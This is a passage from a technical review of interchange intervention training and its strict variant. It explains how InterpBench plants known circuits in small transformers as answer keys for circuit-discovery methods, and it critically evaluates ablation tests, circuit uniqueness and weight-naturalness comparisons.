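| IIT | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

IIT helped a lot with new size combinations, but on its own it did no better with new colours than multi-task training did, and it hardly helped with new directions. Even with both methods together, IIA was only 11.79% for new directions and 8.49% for longer sequences, so the network was clearly not running the program on those inputs.

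The final task, Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain words such as "every", "some" and "not". Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, on this task in 2021 and reached 88.50% accuracy on the test set. For IIT they used a program with one intermediate variable, the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, and aligned it with the activations above the verb in one of six layers. Accuracy and IIA both came close to 100% with layer 6 or later, but accuracy was lower with the earliest layers.

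Data augmentation also gave perfect accuracy on MQNLI, but its IIA was very low. This is the most useful result for anyone who wants to plant a circuit. The two networks answer equally well, but the program describes the internal computation of only the one trained with interchange interventions.

The experiments also suggest that training cannot place a variable at every location in a network. In ResNet18, each quadrant had to be directly above its own digit, and aligning the digits with later layers did not work. Geiger and colleagues report that in ReaSCAN, performance depended substantially on the alignment map and on how they paired examples. Gradient descent has to find weights that route the information through the chosen location, and the architecture can make this easy or practically impossible.

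### Predicting blood glucose

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used IIT to build expert knowledge into a network that predicts the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes after breakfast. Their high-level model was simglucose, a simulator of how the body processes glucose and insulin. They simplified it by collapsing its time steps and removing some terms to get rid of feedback loops. The network had 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's variables, with connections that followed the simulator's. The IIT loss made up 75% of the training objective and the ordinary prediction loss the other 25%.

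They tested the network on 30 simulated patients and repeated the training with 10 random seeds. The table shows the mean squared error in (mg/dL)², with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Minutes after the meal | IIT | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 255.60 (63.83) | 301.47 (118.15) |
| 45 | 538.63 (133.18) | 560.33 (126.24) |
| 60 | 885.20 (175.13) | 981.09 (327.36) |
| 120 | 642.95 (85.93) | 704.50 (202.76) |

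IIT had the lower average error at every horizon, and its results varied less between seeds at three of the four horizons. But the improvement was small compared with that variation. The average absolute error fell by 0.4 to 1.3 mg/dL, for a quantity that typically ranges from 40 to 400. Esponera and Cinà did not test for statistical significance because their sample was small. When they used the regular simulator with its feedback loops, none of their four architectures improved on all measures. The IIT loss fell during training but did not reach zero, so the guarantee does not apply to this network.

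They also warn that IIT will train the network to follow the causal model even if that model is wrong. This is a serious drawback in medicine, but not when planting a circuit, because the researcher wants the network to follow the chosen program whether or not that program describes anything accurately.

### The parts that no swap touches

IIT only swaps activations that the alignment map assigns to a program variable. The formal theory puts the remaining activations in a leftover group, which *Causal Abstraction* describes as essentially ignoring them. That is reasonable for testing whether the program correctly describes the aligned parts. But an answer key for circuit discovery must also identify which components are *not* in the circuit, and IIT does not guarantee that the unaligned components are outside it.

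A variation on the adding network shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that four components each write a number and the output is their sum:

| Component | Aligned with | Writes | On (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $S$ | $a + b$ | 3 |
| B | $c$ | $c$ | 3 |
| C | nothing | $a$ | 1 |
| D | nothing | $-a$ | −1 |

C and D cancel out, so the network answers 6. If we replace A or B with its value from any source input, C and D still cancel and the result matches the program. The IIA is therefore 100% on all million pairs. But if we replace only C with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6), C writes 4 instead of 1 and the network answers 9.

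A discovery method that works by swapping activations would correctly find that C and D each affect the output and include them in the circuit, but both would count as mistakes under the answer key. Gupta and colleagues identify this as the main shortcoming of IIT for their purposes. They note that unaligned components can even do part of the computation that the researcher meant for the aligned ones. SIIT, their stricter version of IIT, adds a loss term to prevent this.

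## Strict interchange intervention training

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) extends IIT by also swapping the unaligned components, which should not change the network's output. Gupta and colleagues motivate it with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the aligned component, A, writes $3x + 2$, B and C write $x$ and $-x$, and the network outputs the sum. As in the adding network, B and C cancel out, so the network passes every IIT check. But if we run the network on input 1 and replace only B's value with its value on input 4, the output is $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ instead of 5.

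Swapping B and C together hides the fault, because 4 and −4 cancel out again. This swap only repeats an IIT check. The three components work in parallel, so a run on 1 with B and C taken from 4 is in the same state as a run on 4 with A taken from 1, and IIT already trains the network to answer 5 in that state. Researchers have to swap B or C alone to expose the fault.

### The strictness loss

SIIT does this with an extra loss term. For an unaligned component $U$, the strictness loss is

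$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, U)\bigr),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer to the base input. The components after $U$ read the altered residual stream and compute as usual, so the loss also penalises an unaligned component that affects the answer only by way of an aligned one.

To see how this removes the cancelling pair, let B write $\beta x$ and C write $-\beta x$. Swapping B changes the output by $\beta(s - b)$. With squared error, the average loss over all pairs is therefore

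$$\beta^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-b)^2\bigr] = 2\beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

If $x$ is a digit from 0 to 9 and $\beta = 1$, this comes to 16.5. The IIT loss and the ordinary task loss are both zero for every $\beta$, so only the strictness loss pushes $\beta$ towards zero.

Because this formula depends on variance, the loss does not penalize a constant contribution from an unaligned component. If B always writes 7 and A writes $3x - 5$, the network gives the right answers and passes both kinds of swap, although its answers would be wrong by 7 without B. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that unaligned components can still contribute a constant, which matters when someone tests a finished model with zero ablation. The loss discourages only variation that reaches the answer, so a component can still write varying values into directions that no later component reads. Their description of the loss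 as making unaligned components constant on the task's inputs is therefore a little too strong. Even a component that looked constant during training may vary on inputs unlike the training data.

The matching score is strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of swaps of unaligned components that leave the network's output unchanged. For one component $U$,

$$\mathrm{SIIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\kappa\bigl(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, U)\bigr) = \kappa\bigl(N_\theta(b)\bigr)\bigr].$$

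With the digits 0 to 9 as inputs, the cancelling network has 100% accuracy and 100% IIA, but its SIIA is 10%, because swapping B or C leaves the output unchanged only when the base and the source are the same digit. SIIA compares the network's output after the swap with its output before the swap, while the loss compares it with the correct answer. These comparisons are equivalent once the network makes no mistakes on the task.

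### Three losses and three updates

In the original algorithm, each batch of base and source inputs leads to three updates of the network's weights:

1. **IIT.** Pick a variable of the high-level model at random. Swap it there, swap the aligned part of the network, and compare the two outputs. Multiply the loss by the IIT weight and update the network.
2. **Strictness.** Pick one unaligned component at random and swap it. Compare the network's output with the correct answer to the base input, multiply the loss by the strictness weight, and update again.
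3. **Behaviour.** Run the network on the base input without any swap and compare its output with the correct answer. Multiply the loss by the behaviour weight and update a third time.

The high-level model stays fixed throughout. Without the behaviour loss, a network could overfit to the swapped runs and do worse on normal ones. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an update that improves the match with the program can undo some of the progress on strictness.

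### How the InterpBench models were made

For nearly all of InterpBench, the high-level model is the compiled Tracr transformer, and its variables are attention heads and MLP blocks. The training code gets the label for an IIT swap by performing the same swap in the compiled model and taking its output. Any program Tracr can compile can therefore serve as a target without further manual work.

Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four heads per layer, where compiled models usually have one or two, so that some heads would be outside the circuit. They halved the size of the vectors inside each head, set the width of the residual stream to the head size times the number of heads, and made the MLP blocks four times as wide as the stream. They mapped each layer of the compiled model to the same layer of the new network, matching the compiled MLP to that layer's MLP and each compiled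 head to a randomly chosen head in the layer. The random choice should not make training harder, since the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. It also prevents a discovery method from scoring well by always picking the first head.

They trained the 16 main models as follows:

- The training set contained 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, depending on the task, and the validation set was a fifth of that size.
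- The loss was cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones.
- The optimiser was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512.
- The IIT and behaviour weights were both 1, and the strictness weight was between 0.4 and 10.
- Training continued until IIA and SIIA both reached 100% on the validation set.

Training a model usually took between one and eight hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. This is little compute by machine learning standards, but training is still far slower than compiling.

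All but one of the 16 tasks used a strictness weight between 0.4 and 1. Nine used 0.4, one used 0.5 and five used 1. The exception used 10. It was `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so a small error adds very little to the loss once squared, which might explain why it needed a heavier penalty. But the other numerical task also produces fractions and trained successfully with 0.4.

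The suite also includes a model of indirect object identification (IOI), to show that SIIT works with a circuit written by hand rather than in RASP. Its high-level model simplifies the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. One head finds the first position of a repeated token, another passes on the repeated name, and a name mover raises the scores of all the other names. The network has six layers of four heads each and a width of 64, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. The IIT and strictness losses apply to the last token, where the network predicts the answer, and count ten times as much as the cross-entropy loss on the other tokens.

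The ground truth for this model is less detailed because Gupta and colleagues mapped each part of the circuit to a whole layer. The training therefore specifies which layer should do each step, but not how that step is split among the layer's heads.

### A revised algorithm

InterpBench later grew by 69 models, which Gupta and colleagues trained with a revised algorithm that Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso suggested in 2024. Garriga-Alonso had also worked on the original.

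The revised algorithm adds the three losses together and makes one update per batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{IIT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} + w_{\text{strict}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} + w_{\text{beh}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

The network then descends towards a minimum of one function instead of the minima of three functions in turn. The summed loss had trained worse than the separate updates with Adam's usual settings, so those settings were changed too. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, and the setting $\beta_2$ controls how quickly older gradients fade from that average. The average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates at the usual value of 0.999, but only about ten at the new value of 0.9. The learning rate also now falls steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training.

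The last change is to swap a random subset of the unaligned components together, rather than a single one, including each with a probability of 50%. This is meant to guard against backup behaviour, in which some components take over when an intervention disables others, as happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small. If training swapped only one unaligned component at a time, the rest might learn to compensate for it and could then keep influencing the answer without increasing the strictness loss.

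We can construct a network whose flaw single swaps would miss. Suppose that A writes $3x + 2$ to the output, while B and C each write a copy of $x$ that only a later component, D, reads. D also reads the input directly and adds $(B - x)(C - x)$ to the output. This term is zero on every normal run and stays zero if we swap only B, only C or only D, so the network has perfect SIIA under the original sampling. But if we run the network on 1 and swap in both B and C from a run on 3, D adds $2 \times 2$ and the network outputs 9 instead of 5. The new sampling swaps B and C but not D one time in eight.

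This example only shows that backup behaviour is compatible with a perfect score. The claim that SIIT networks learn it is a conjecture based on reasoning about the loss, not on observing the behaviour in a trained network. The new sampling seems worthwhile anyway, because it is also better at finding cancelling pairs. In a network with eight unaligned components, the chance of swapping exactly one member of a given pair is a quarter under the original algorithm and a half under the new one.

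Many of the later models come with settings files. *Add new models* is an upload of ten of these models to the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the user iarcuschin, presumably Iván Arcuschin, one of InterpBench's creators. An earlier upload by iarcuschin with the same title contains more. The right-hand column below uses the settings files from both uploads.

| | 16 main models | Later models |
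|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | Three | One |
| Unaligned components swapped | One at a time | Each with probability 0.5 |
| IIT weight | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour weight | 1 | 0.4 |
| Strictness weight | 0.4 to 10 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001, falling to 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256 |
| Target for IIA and SIIA | 100% | 99.9% |

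The later models therefore meet a slightly lower standard. Most have an SIIA above 99.9%, but a model that counts how often each token occurs reached only 99.623%, so nearly four in every 1,000 swaps outside its circuit still changed the output. Because all the changes were made at the same time, we can't tell from the finished models which changes helped.

The `detach_while_caching` setting, also in these files, may matter more than any in the table. Judging by its name, it treats the activations recorded from the source input as constants, so no gradient flows back into the source run. Without that gradient, the aligned component would have to learn to store the right information mostly from the other two losses, which are computed with the aligned components running normally on the base input. The behaviour loss would then be essential to planting the circuit, as well as a safeguard against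 overfitting.

The uploads also list each network's size. A version of `frac_prevs` for longer inputs has two layers and a width of 120, with four heads and an MLP block in each layer. Its heads and MLP blocks contain 345,600 weights. The program needs one head and one MLP block, so eight of the ten components are outside the circuit. Many of the other networks are only four dimensions wide, and each of their heads works on a single number. These networks have 384 weights each, excluding biases and embeddings.

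### How reliably the training works

Gupta and colleagues varied the strictness weight on four randomly chosen tasks. They fixed the other two weights at 1 and trained for at most ten passes through the data. On average, a strictness weight of 0.5 gave the best accuracy, IIA and SIIA. Lower values reduced SIIA and lowered the test scores by up to 20%. Higher values reduced IIA, but by at most 10%. So it seems safer to set the weight a little too high than too low.

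They also trained networks for seven tasks from ten random starting points each, stopping after 20 passes. The standard deviation, averaged over the tasks, was about 7 percentage points for accuracy, 9 for IIA and 8 for SIIA. Results hardly varied on some tasks and varied a lot on others. Some tasks had not reached 100% when these short runs ended, so part of the variation probably comes from differences in how fast the networks learn rather than in how good they eventually become. The settings files allow up to 1,000 passes for the later models, and some experiments went up to 3,000.

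The team also seems to have retried some tasks after the first settings failed. The models listed in iarcuschin's earlier upload all have a strictness weight of 0.4 and the same random seed, 67. In the later upload, six of the ten models have a weight of 1 with seed 67, and the other four have a weight of 0.7 with seed 92. The retries are an inference, because the files record only the runs that produced a released model. Retrying is harmless if each finished model passes the same tests, but it makes the number of models in InterpBench a poor guide to how often SIIT succeeds.

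In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) give a better indication. They needed more models to train a neural network that finds circuits, so they applied InterpBench's SIIT procedure to 30 further programs from TracrBench, Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. They reloaded each network from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on new inputs. One program did not compile within the time limit and 21 networks failed the check, which left eight.

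This is a poor success rate, especially as the check covered only the networks' answers, which the behaviour loss trains directly. But it may understate what SIIT can do. InterpBench already contained 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the rest may have been harder than average, and tuning the weights and seeds for each task would probably have made a few more succeed.

Failures like these are easy to detect and mainly waste computing time, but they also affect which algorithms researchers test on, because a benchmark of successful runs favours programs that gradient descent can easily fit into the assigned components. Occasionally a defective model is still released, and Tan and colleagues had to exclude one of InterpBench's models for this reason.

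## Checking that a trained network runs the intended circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main InterpBench models until IIA reached 100% on the validation data, so on that data, swapping an aligned component has the same effect as in the program. To check whether the unaligned components have no effect, they measure the effect of every component separately.

### Node effect and normalised KL divergence

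The node effect of a component $V$ is the share of swaps after which the network gives a wrong answer to the base input. Over a set $P$ of test pairs,

$$\mathrm{effect}(V) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,\,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\kappa\bigl(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, V)\bigr) \neq y_b\bigr].$$

If the network makes no mistakes without a swap, the effect of an unaligned component is 1 minus its SIIA. For numerical answers, a change of 0.05 or more counts as a different answer.

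A component in the circuit can have an effect well below 1. In the adding program, swapping $S$ from (1, 4, 6) into (2, 3, 7) changes nothing, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both equal 5. An aligned component's effect should therefore be compared with that of its counterpart in the compiled model, rather than with 1.

Node effect misses any change too small to alter the top answer. For tasks with categorical outputs, Gupta and colleagues also use a normalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

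$$d_V(b, s) = \frac{D\bigl(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, V),\, y_b\bigr) - D\bigl(N_\theta(b),\, y_b\bigr)}{D\bigl(N_\theta(s),\, y_b\bigr) - D\bigl(N_\theta(b),\, y_b\bigr)}.$$

$D$ measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the correct answer. With a single correct answer, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that answer. The normalised divergence is 0 if the swap did no harm and 1 if it did as much harm as replacing the whole base input with the source. Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the base input, 0.01 on the source input and 0.6 after the swap. The top answer is still right, so this swap adds nothing to the node effect, but the normalised divergence is about 0.11.

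### IIT and SIIT compared

To find out what the strictness loss contributes, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks in the same way but with a strictness weight of zero, which is ordinary IIT. They plotted node effects for seven randomly chosen tasks. In the IIT models, components outside the circuit consistently had high effects. In the SIIT models, as in the compiled ones, effects were high inside the circuit and close to zero outside it. Results were similar when they used KL divergence on five categorical tasks, although the SIIT models did not match the compiled ones exactly. This is unsurprising because training rewarded the right answers, not the compiled model's exact probabilities.

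On 12 of the 16 main tasks, the largest effect of any component outside an SIIT model's circuit rounds to 0.00. It is 0.01 on two others, 0.04 on a task that extracts the unique tokens, and 0.09 on `frac_prevs`. On 11 tasks, every component inside the circuit has an effect of 1. In the model of indirect object identification, components inside the circuit have effects of at least 0.48, and those outside have effects of at most 0.001. But in GPT-2 small, the effects of components inside and outside the circuit overlap.

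The result for `frac_prevs` is a little worrying, because this model had the highest strictness weight and reached 100% SIIA in validation. Either its SIIA was lower on the test inputs, or the two measurements used different tolerances.

The model that copies its input unchanged has another oddity. The published quartiles fit a circuit of two components, one with an effect of 1 and the other with an effect of 0. The ground-truth circuit includes the component with no effect because the program has a counterpart for it. A discovery method that tests components by swapping them would leave it out and score lower as a result.

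### Replacing single components with means and zeros

These tests use the same intervention as training, so good results are expected. For a more independent check, Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with mean ablation and zero ablation.

Mean ablation gives results close to those from swapping. The largest effect outside the circuit is the same for both methods to two decimal places on every task. Effects inside the circuit are smaller with mean ablation than with swapping, probably because an average activation often still leads to a common answer.

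With zero ablation, however, at least one component outside the circuit has a measurable effect on eight of the 16 tasks. The worst task is case 4 in InterpBench's numbering, which computes the share of opening tokens so far minus the share of closing tokens. Half of its outside components have effects of 0.75 or more, and one reaches 1.0, which is higher than any component inside the circuit. On case 20, which detects spam, zeroing the circuit's own components never changes the answer, while zeroing one of the others changes it 10% of the time. Someone relying on zero ablation would therefore leave out the circuit's components and include one that isn't part of it.

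Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the planted circuits are not entirely correct, but they also point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A more specific explanation is that zero ablation removes the constant contributions that the strictness loss permits.

The same thing happens in pretrained language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations barely varied, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that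 the model's performance depended on, and there was no sign that it carried information about the particular question.

Constants may not explain all the results in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues report that most of the outside components with high zero-ablation effects have small activations that vary little. Their example is a head in the last layer of the `frac_prevs` model, with an effect of 0.42 and an activation norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. If the 0.55 is the spread across inputs, it is more than a third of the average, so this head is far less constant than Yavuz's neurons. Some of the spread could come from differences between positions, which a swap at the same position would preserve. Gupta and colleagues also say they do not understand the role of one MLP in another model.

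### Replacing everything outside the circuit

The hardest test is to ablate all the outside components together and see whether the circuit can still do the task. The table shows 10 of the 16 tasks. The first two columns of numbers give the largest effect of any single outside component, and the last two give accuracy after ablating all of them.

| Case and task | Swap one | Zero one | Mean-ablate all | Zero all |
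|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: share of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0 | 0.131 |
| 4: share of opening minus closing tokens | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| 8: copy the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| 19: remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.829 | 0.527 |
| 20: detect spam | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| 21: extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
| 26: repeat tokens cumulatively | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
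| 29: abbreviate each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| 36: classify emojis by sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 37: reverse words, with exceptions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.837 | 0.548 |

Only cases 20 and 36 keep full accuracy under mean ablation. In seven of the 16 models, swapping, mean-ablating or zeroing any one component outside the intended circuit has no measurable effect, but six of those seven lose accuracy when all the outside components are mean-ablated together.

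Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the drops. One is that the tasks with numerical answers, cases 3 and 4, use a strict tolerance of 0.05. They show how the accuracy of case 3 under mean ablation depends on this choice:

| Tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Close to 0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

This explains why the score is exactly zero, but it does not show that the circuit still works. The right answers on this task are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5. Even at a generous tolerance of 0.1, 71% of the circuit's answers are wrong. Mean-ablating a single component inside the circuit makes between 71% and 80% of answers wrong at the original tolerance, so ablating everything outside it causes more errors. Tolerance also cannot explain the drop in case 8 or the other classification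 tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong.

The other, more convincing reason is that ablating many components at once can push the network's activations into states that never occur normally. In cases 29 and 35, accuracy is higher with zero ablation than with mean ablation, which suggests that the result depends partly on the arbitrary replacement values.

If every outside component were constant on the task's inputs, its average would equal its usual value, and mean-ablating any number of them would change nothing. (An average over positions could still disturb a component that writes a different constant at each position.) The drop therefore suggests that the outside components vary and that the circuit's components read some of this variation. Each outside component might shift the output too little to change an answer by itself, but the shifts could add up. Some might also compensate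 for others, which testing one component at a time cannot reveal.

Swapping all the outside components at once would help decide between these explanations, because each component would then hold a value it really produces. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran this check on ten of the later InterpBench models. On 100 test inputs, each with replacement activations from three others, the models' answers matched their normal ones 97.33% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence for those ten models, but it does not settle the question for the 16 main ones, because only the later models were trained on swaps of random subsets of outside components.

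Geng and colleagues also show how much such a score depends on the task. They replaced 75% of the connections in each circuit with random others, keeping the circuit the same size. Agreement fell to about 10% or less on eight of the nine tasks where this was possible. The ninth task is to return the last element of a sequence and fill the rest with zeros. There, the mostly wrong circuits still averaged 90.19%, compared with 97.33% for the right one. A high score on that task is weak evidence that a circuit is right, because almost any circuit can output zeros.

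### What the labels do not specify

SIIT swaps the output of a whole attention head, so its labels do not specify how the head produces that output. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it moves. Each of the three is computed from the residual stream with its own matrix, and discovery methods usually treat them as separate inputs.

Two heads can compute the same output in different ways. Suppose a head should write 1 if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise. One such head always attends to the current position, where the value is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. Another gives every ordinary position a value of 1 and the start token a value of 0, and its query directs attention to the current position if the token is "x" and to the start token otherwise. Swapping the head's output has the same effect in both networks, so this test can't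 show whether the information enters through the value, as in the first, or through the query, as in the second.

Gupta and colleagues leave this choice to gradient descent, so when they score a discovery method, they count the whole head as found if the method selects any of its three inputs. Tan and colleagues do the same. This rule is fair given what the training controls, but it gives full credit to a method that selects the wrong input to the right head.

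The labelled edges are less certain than the labelled components for a similar reason. A swap changes what a component sends to every later component at once, so the training never tests any edge on its own. Geng and colleagues had to keep all the outgoing connections of each labelled component to reproduce the circuit's behaviour, because the listed edges alone could leave out contributions that the original test preserves. Their high agreement scores therefore support the choice of components more than the choice of edges. In Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's outgoing edges, rather than only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

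The labels also depend on the inputs used in training. If a researcher corrupts a prompt in a way that the training data never included, a method might be penalized for finding a real effect outside the circuit.

### Whether the circuit is unique

A method scores lower on a benchmark if it returns a circuit other than the labelled one. This is reasonable only if the other circuit is not an equally good answer.

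Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork of this network on its own and found 85 that gave all the right answers. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the units in each of these subnetworks as logic gates.

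They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might run. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect IIA therefore does not establish which algorithm a network runs or where.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The problem became less severe when a network had to learn several tasks, at least up to four. InterpBench models don't get this benefit because each has only one task.

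However, these networks were trained without a strictness loss. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria might help, particularly requiring researchers to justify leaving out a component by showing what effect it has. SIIT trains networks to meet a similar criterion.

Suppose a set of components counts as a circuit only if swapping any combination of the components outside it changes no answers. Every circuit must then contain every component with a node effect above zero, because swapping such a component alone changes at least one answer. If the planted circuit meets this condition and all its components have node effects above zero, every other circuit contains it, so it is the unique smallest circuit.

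This argument does not apply to all of InterpBench. Case 8 has an idle component, so its labelled circuit is not the smallest. For the 16 main models, we do not know whether every combination of swaps is harmless. The argument also establishes only the choice of components, not a unique algorithm, because several programs can describe the same components equally well.

For edges, the evidence is weaker still. On the ten later models, Geng and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits with as many edges as their version of the labelled circuit. The EAP-IG circuits averaged 100% agreement with the full network on seven tasks and at least 99.7% on the other three. They scored the same as the labelled circuit on one task and higher on nine, so behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer the labelled edges. But these circuits need not represent different mechanisms. Keeping every outgoing connection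 had expanded one labelled circuit from 30 edges to 587, so circuits could share the important edges and differ in the others.

Later work mostly accepts that explanations need not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but calls for other frameworks to complement it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) assumes non-uniqueness and examines how much the evidence for a circuit changes when analysts make different but defensible choices. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. That may be enough for someone who wants to use a circuit, but not for a benchmark that has to mark each edge as right or wrong.

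Yavuz looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. In one example, a model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and replacing the activations of 12 neurons changes the answer to "Simba". For each of about ten such questions in three models, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

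This shows that such a group is often larger than it needs to be, but it is weaker evidence that the model has two separate mechanisms. If many neurons each push the answer slightly towards "Simba", any large enough set of them will produce that answer. Consistent with this, separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

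## Comparing the weights with those of ordinarily trained networks

The main reason to plant a circuit by training instead of compiling it is that the weights should look natural. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the `frac_prevs` program. They took the output matrix of the first MLP block from four networks: the compiled model, an ordinarily trained model, an IIT model and an SIIT model. The trained networks had the compiled model's architecture, so all four had the same number of components.

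Gupta and colleagues centred each set of weights by subtracting its mean, then sorted the weights into bins to make a histogram. They compared the histograms using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of weights that fall into bin $i$ in the two histograms. Identical histograms have a divergence of zero.

| | Ordinarily trained | Compiled | SIIT |
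|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | | |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 9.83 | |
| IIT | 0.12 | 9.89 | 0.04 |

For scale, two bell curves centred on zero have a divergence of about 0.16 if one is 1.4 times as wide as the other. So the SIIT weights are close to the ordinary ones, though not identical, and the compiled weights are far from them. The exact values depend on the bin width and on how one treats empty bins, which can make the divergence infinite, but these choices are unlikely to reverse such a large gap.

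However, the evidence covers only one matrix from one task, and the networks are built differently from the released `frac_prevs` model, which has extra attention heads. The matrix is also part of the circuit, in the MLP block that computes whether each token is an "x". The strictness loss acts on components outside the circuit, so we would expect to see its effects there.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points would differ somewhat too, and we can't tell whether 0.16 is small without knowing how much they differ. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the gap between IIT and SIIT is small. The strictness loss might make weights slightly less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the gap too small to support any substantial claim and leave more sophisticated analyses to future work. Tan and colleagues repeat the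 claim that SIIT produces more natural weight distributions, but they cite this result rather than measuring it themselves.

All of this concerns the comparison with a small ordinary network, not with a pretrained language model.

### What a histogram leaves out

Even if the histograms matched perfectly for every matrix, the networks could be very different, because a histogram ignores where each weight is. Consider

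$$A = \begin{bmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ both contain two 2s and two 0s. But $B$ doubles every vector, while $A$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(2x+2y,\ 0)$ and so loses all information about the difference between $x$ and $y$.

Singular values capture this difference. Any matrix can be written as $USV^\top$, so it stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions (the columns of $V$) by a singular value (a diagonal entry of $S$) and sends it to one of a set of perpendicular output directions (the columns of $U$). The singular values of $A$ are $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ and 0, while those of $B$ are 2 and 2. Their squares add up to 8 in both cases, because this sum always equals the sum of the squared weights. An uncentred histogram therefore fixes the total but not how it is divided among directions.

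The problem is more obvious if we shuffle the weights of a trained matrix, because the shuffled matrix has exactly zero divergence from the original. By this measure it is more natural than the SIIT matrix, although a network with shuffled weights would almost certainly fail at its task.

Rotating the residual stream of a compiled model, and adjusting every component to match, also makes the histogram misleading. The 14 × 14 matrix of the working head in `frac_prevs` generally goes from one nonzero entry to 196, which removes the spike at zero but leaves the matrix's rank at one.

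### Sparsity and effective rank

Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero or too small to matter in practice. Compiled matrices are mostly zeros because each variable has its own dimensions. Random matrices have almost no exact zeros, and neither do ordinarily trained ones, because gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. The histogram already captures sparsity, which probably accounts for most of the 6.87.

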